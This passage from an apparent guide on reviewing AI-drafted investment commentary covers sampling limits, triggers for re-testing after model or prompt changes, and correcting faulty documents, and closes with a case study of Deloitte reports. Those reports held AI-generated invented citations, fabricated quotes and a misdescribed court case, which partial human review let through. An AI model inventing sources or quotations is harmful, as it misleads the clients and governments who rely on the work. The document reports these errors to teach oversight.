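| 30% | 3 | More than 20 years | Almost never |
| 30% | 1 | 10 weeks | 1 year |

Reviewers who catch only 30% of faulty commentaries would rarely find four in a sample of 80, so the schedule would almost never react. Lowering the limit restores the schedule's speed of response but causes more false alarms. The firm should therefore set the limit to suit its measured detection rate and change it if the rate changes.

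The firm could also investigate after a single failed week. It would then notice the rise after four weeks on average, but would investigate needlessly about twice a year. That seems acceptable because each investigation takes only a few hours, and the firm would still tighten review only after a second failure.

Quarterly totals help detect smaller rises in the error rate. If reviewers catch 80% of faulty commentaries, they would find about 17 among the quarter's 1,040 at a true error rate of 2%, and about 33 at 4%. A limit of 24 would catch the higher rate about 94% of the time and give a false alarm in about 3% of quarters at the lower rate. All these figures assume that errors are independent.

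### Changes that should reopen a stage gate

Sampling results apply only to the system that produced the sampled documents. ISO applies its standard separately to each production process, and a new drafting model is effectively a new process. Suppose the firm has checked 900 commentaries from the old model and found nine faulty, then checks 100 from the new one and finds five. Combining the two samples gives an error rate of 1.4%, but the estimate for the model now in use is 5%.

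| Change | Why earlier results may not carry over |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new model may make mistakes that the automated checks weren't built to find |
| Prompt | A request for shorter text may lead the model to drop risk warnings |
| Data feed | A field with the same name may contain returns before fees instead of after them |
| Product | Accurate commentary on shares is weak evidence about products with more complicated terms |
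| Audience | Wording that suits a professional investor may mislead a retail client, and different rules may apply |
| Market conditions | A test in a rising market includes few large losses or suspended funds |

The firm controls most of these changes, but a supplier may update a model without telling the firm. The contract should require notice, and the firm's software should record the model version for every draft. The firm doesn't control market changes, so it needs a written trigger, such as a 10% fall in a major benchmark or any fund suspending withdrawals.

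Repeating the whole gate after every small change to a prompt would take a lot of work, and staff might stop reporting changes to avoid it. It would be more practical to test minor changes on a fixed set of past client records and then use tightened review for a few weeks. If the firm switches to a new model, it should return to trial runs. It can have the old and new models draft commentaries from the same past records to see whether the new one makes more mistakes.

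### Correcting commentaries that clients already have

Suppose a client complains that a commentary compares a fund with the wrong benchmark. The firm should:

1. Stop releasing commentaries that mention the fund.
2. Find every other commentary affected by the same cause, which may include those about other funds if a new prompt was to blame.
3. Withdraw the faulty versions from the client website, but keep copies.
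4. Have someone who didn't approve the originals check the replacements.
5. Tell each recipient what was wrong, what the correct figure is and whether the mistake might have affected a decision.
6. Record how someone found the error and how many clients it affected, and decide whether to tighten review.

Replacing the file quietly isn't enough, because a client may have saved the old one or already acted on it.

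To find every affected commentary, the firm needs to have kept the prompt, the model version, the source data as it stood at the time, the automated check results, any edits, the approver's name, the time of approval, the exact text sent and the recipient. Running the prompt again later may not reproduce the text, since the model may write something different and the source data may have changed. Without these records, staff might have to reread a whole quarter's commentaries to find the 50 affected.

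A publisher can correct a web page and add a dated notice, and anyone who reads it afterwards gets the right information. But correcting investment research doesn't undo the trades clients have already made based on it. Suppose a research note says that a retailer's sales grew 12% when they grew 2%, and a client buys 5,000 shares at £10 as a result. If the firm corrects the note the next day and the price falls to £9, the client has lost £5,000.

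The firm should send such a correction through the channel it used for the original, and to every recipient at the same time, because a client who heard first could sell before the others. It may also need legal advice on compensation. Portfolio commentaries fall in between. Many clients will do nothing after reading one, but some may put more money into a fund because the commentary wrongly said it had beaten its benchmark.

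### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet certain requirements. The report, dated 4 July 2025, wasn't regulated financial content, but official letters and emails show in unusual detail how its errors got through and how Deloitte corrected them.

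Three days before that date, department staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *TCF Assurance Review*, 2025). None of them concerned whether the cited works existed.

The report cited a journal article that didn't exist and attributed two books to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that she had never written. It also quoted a judge, whose name it misspelt, from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

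Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report and alerted the media, according to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He became suspicious because he had never heard of a book attributed to Crawford, and its title seemed outside her field. Seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist asked the department about the references. In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025) forwarded the questions to Deloitte and asked for a same-day answer.

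In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used AI tools just before issuing the report to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. People had then reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors. A firm might easily treat such finishing tasks as too minor for a new stage gate.

In the September letter, Deloitte said that the AI output had been reviewed in line with its training and policies. In an apology on 14 October, however, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department disputed the claim that Deloitte had told it what caused the errors. Rishniw wrote that the department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, and that Deloitte staff had apologised for the citations without mentioning AI.

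#### How Deloitte corrected it

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a separate review of the whole report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the references one by one. The department probably missed at least one error, because it marked as accurate two entries that placed the same article in different journals. It also noted that some cited web pages had changed since the report came out, which is a reason to save sources along with the draft.

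The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version of the report on 3 October. According to Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, the reference list shrank from 141 works to 127. The notice on the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte had told the department that it had also corrected the summary of the court case, but the notice left this out, so its readers wouldn't have known that the report had misdescribed the case.

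Deloitte and the department said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. But Rudge told The Guardian, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more new ones. This suggested to him that the original claims hadn't been based on any particular source. A correction is more convincing if the firm checks each claim against the evidence rather than looking for new evidence to support it.

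The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original, to make further corrections, according to a later notice on its page.

Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587 of about A$440,000, or 22%. The Department of Finance gave that figure at a Senate hearing, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Australian Greens, who wanted a full refund. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. In December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

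#### A second Deloitte report in 2026

Similar problems appeared in 2026 in an A$166,000 report that Deloitte wrote for the state of Western Australia on merging three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes invented references and totals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. In one scenario, the report gave the sum of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million.

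Deloitte said it had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so the arithmetic mistakes may not have come from AI. Ordinary software could have caught them either way. Western Australia suspended Deloitte from most of its government contracts for three months and demanded the full fee back, according to *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, an ABC News story reposted by Head Topics. Deloitte hadn't yet refunded the fee when the state announced the suspension.
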